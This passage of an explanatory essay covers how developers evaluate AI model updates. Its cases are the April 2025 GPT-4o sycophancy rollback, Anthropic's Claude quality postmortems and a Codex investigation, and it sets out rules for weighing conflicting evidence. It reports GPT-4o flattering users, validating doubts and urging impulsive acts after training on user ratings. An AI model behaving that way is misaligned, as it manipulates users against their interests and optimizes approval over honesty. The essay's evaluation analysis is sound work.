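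Averages can also hide serious damage to a few people. If a candidate raises satisfaction by 1 point for 99% of users and lowers it by 30 points for the other 1%, the average still rises by about 0.7 points. Separate results for each group would reveal the damage only if the developer knew which group to look at.

Rare failures may not appear at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

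(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate may still be 1 in 1,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 daily failures. The calculation assumes that somebody checked all 3,000 conversations and would have recognised a failure.

Comparing rare failures between versions takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000, the developer needs about 235,000 conversations with each version. An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions, so it does not detect a fault they share.

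### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on such ratings can favour agreeable answers over good ones.

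The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

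OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

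OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or a tester's impression. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

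### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI's explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain than its account of what it changed, tested and decided. Its early assessment is that the changes together "may have played a part". It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

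OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. A *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is more definite and reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This fits the experiments on training with user approval. A stronger test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs reward and measure how much less it flatters people, but none of the three accounts describes such a test.

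Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

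This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but didn't record it as a test result. In that case, the people who decided on the release may have received a vaguer warning than the testers could have given.

### After the rollback

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI tested HH only against GG, the comparison would not have revealed any sycophancy they shared.

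OpenAI built the missing measure of sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations and GPT-5's main model a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the offline improvement may come partly from optimizing for the test. The live result is better evidence because it comes from a random sample of real answers, although OpenAI calls it preliminary.

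When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

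The pressure to please users also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, by Tangermann, describes a later memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann interprets this as a return to chasing engagement, but the phrase could also refer to using complaints to find faults.

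### Users who noticed what the tests missed

In the GPT-4o case, users in the A/B test approved of a fault that experts had sensed. At Anthropic, users twice noticed faults that the company's tests had missed.

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious errors in code. The third sometimes made the software exclude the most probable next word.

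The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made it much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

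A fault like this is hard to see in an average. If misrouted answers fail 20 percentage points more often than others, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate by only 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 tasks with an 80% pass rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to detect that rise. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes the faults harder to detect in tests.

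The complaints were noisy too. Suppose users normally send 200 complaints a day, and a misrouted answer is three times as likely as any other to prompt one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the developer would receive about three extra complaints a day, while chance would make the daily total vary by about 14. With 16% misrouted, there would be 64 extra. This may be why Anthropic couldn't distinguish the early reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

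Sorting complaints by server would reveal the fault much sooner. In the same example, the affected 0.8% of requests would normally produce about 48 complaints in 30 days, but with the fault they would produce 144. The developer could see this increase even if total complaints had hardly changed.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating the feedback users send, more sensitive evaluations, and continuous tests on the live systems, but didn't propose abandoning the privacy protections.

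### Claude Code in 2026

A second wave of complaints began in early March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the analysis, Claude Code had begun to edit files after reading less of the surrounding code, made more mistakes and needed more correction. Other users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making the model worse to save computing power.

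Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* denies this and identifies three changes to the product:

| Change | Period | What went wrong | Why it passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, so that the model thought for less time | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss of intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
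| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive | The bug appeared only after an hour's inactivity, and other internal changes hid it |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Coding became worse | Weeks of testing showed no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

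Anthropic made the first change because some users had complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It gave everyone a faster default, and people who cared more about quality then complained. Neither group's complaints showed what most users would prefer.

The second bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many employees weren't using exactly the same version as customers, so Anthropic now wants more of them to use the public one. It has also promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce risky changes gradually. The company says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting examples that engineers could reproduce.

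Users were right that quality had fallen, but not necessarily about the cause. Complaints are often good evidence that something has gone wrong but much weaker evidence of why. Laurenzo's analysis dates the decline from late February, before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself. The decline may also have had a cause that the postmortem doesn't cover.

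### Three rules for conflicting evidence

A developer can settle a conflict between results by combining them all into a single score and releasing the candidate if the score rises. Schultzberg and colleagues note that a combined score removes contradictions, but that designing a good one takes long research and broad agreement within a company. A large gain in return visits can also offset a loss of honesty, and the score leaves out an expert's unease unless someone turns it into a number.

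A second rule lets any source block the release. This prevents developers from releasing an update that improves one measure but harms another, but it also blocks many good updates. Suppose a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Schultzberg and colleagues show that developers have to correct for this when they plan the test. Raising the chance of passing each guardrail to 96% would keep the overall chance at 80% or more, but would require almost twice as many users.

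A developer can't make an expert's intuition more precise by adding users. Suppose 100 updates have passed every measured test, but 10 of them have a serious hidden fault. Expert testers are uneasy about 7 of these 10, and also about 18 of the 90 sound updates. A third rule is to treat their unease as a reason to investigate. If an investigation finds the fault in 6 of the 7 faulty updates and clears 15 of the 18 sound ones, the results are:

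| Rule | Faulty updates released | Sound updates blocked | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the average | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Let any source block | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Investigate conflicts | 4 | 3 | 25 |

Only 7 of the 25 warnings are correct, but ignoring all of them could still be a mistake. Blocking is better than following the average if a faulty release does more than about 2.6 times (18/7) as much damage as losing a sound update. Compared with blocking, investigating saves 15 sound updates but requires 25 investigations and lets through one more faulty release. It is a good choice when investigations take little effort and the possible harm is moderate. If the harm could be irreversible, blocking may be safer.

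Nobody outside these companies knows the rate of false alarms. The GPT-4o case is famous partly because the testers were right. If they had disliked an earlier update that turned out well, OpenAI would have had no reason to publish a postmortem. A developer can measure the rate by having testers record before each release what they expect to go wrong and how confident they are, then comparing these predictions with what happens.

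The three rules would probably have led to different decisions in the two companies' cases:

| Rule | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the average | Release the update, as OpenAI did | Do nothing, because the evaluations look normal |
| Let any source block | Keep the previous version, which is also sycophantic | Undo recent changes when complaints rise, which may remove some of the bugs |
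| Investigate conflicts | Delay the release and find out what feels off | Look for the cause while the evaluations still look normal |

OpenAI could have started investigating GPT-4o by asking the testers for examples. It could then have given HH and GG the same prompts, such as a bad business idea or a one-sided account of a quarrel, and had people count how often each version flattered the user. This might have taken only a few days, and it could also have revealed the problem in the version that was already live.

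Investigating eventually worked for Claude in 2025, although Anthropic began weeks after the first reports. Blocking would have been less useful because the faults were already live. Undoing the 29 August change would have greatly reduced the misrouting but left the other two bugs in place. In 2026, a strict blocking rule would have stopped the reduction in default effort, because Anthropic's own tests had shown a small loss of intelligence, but not the other two changes, which passed all the checks Anthropic ran beforehand.

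Investigations can take a lot of work even when they find no major fault. In October 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse, although the main product measures and staff experience showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full-time. Everyone at OpenAI switched to the same set-up as customers, and the team began sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also improved the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the answer.

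The team found several small faults, but no single large one that explained the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarising long conversations reduced accuracy. A bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests alone might have missed these faults, and some of the complaints may have had no technical cause.

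A developer can limit the delay from an investigation by setting a deadline and deciding in advance what to do if the findings are inconclusive. Before a release, the safer default is usually to keep the current version, since users wait only a few more days for a possible improvement. After a release, the safer default depends on how easily the developer can undo the change and whether the older version has its own faults, as GG did.
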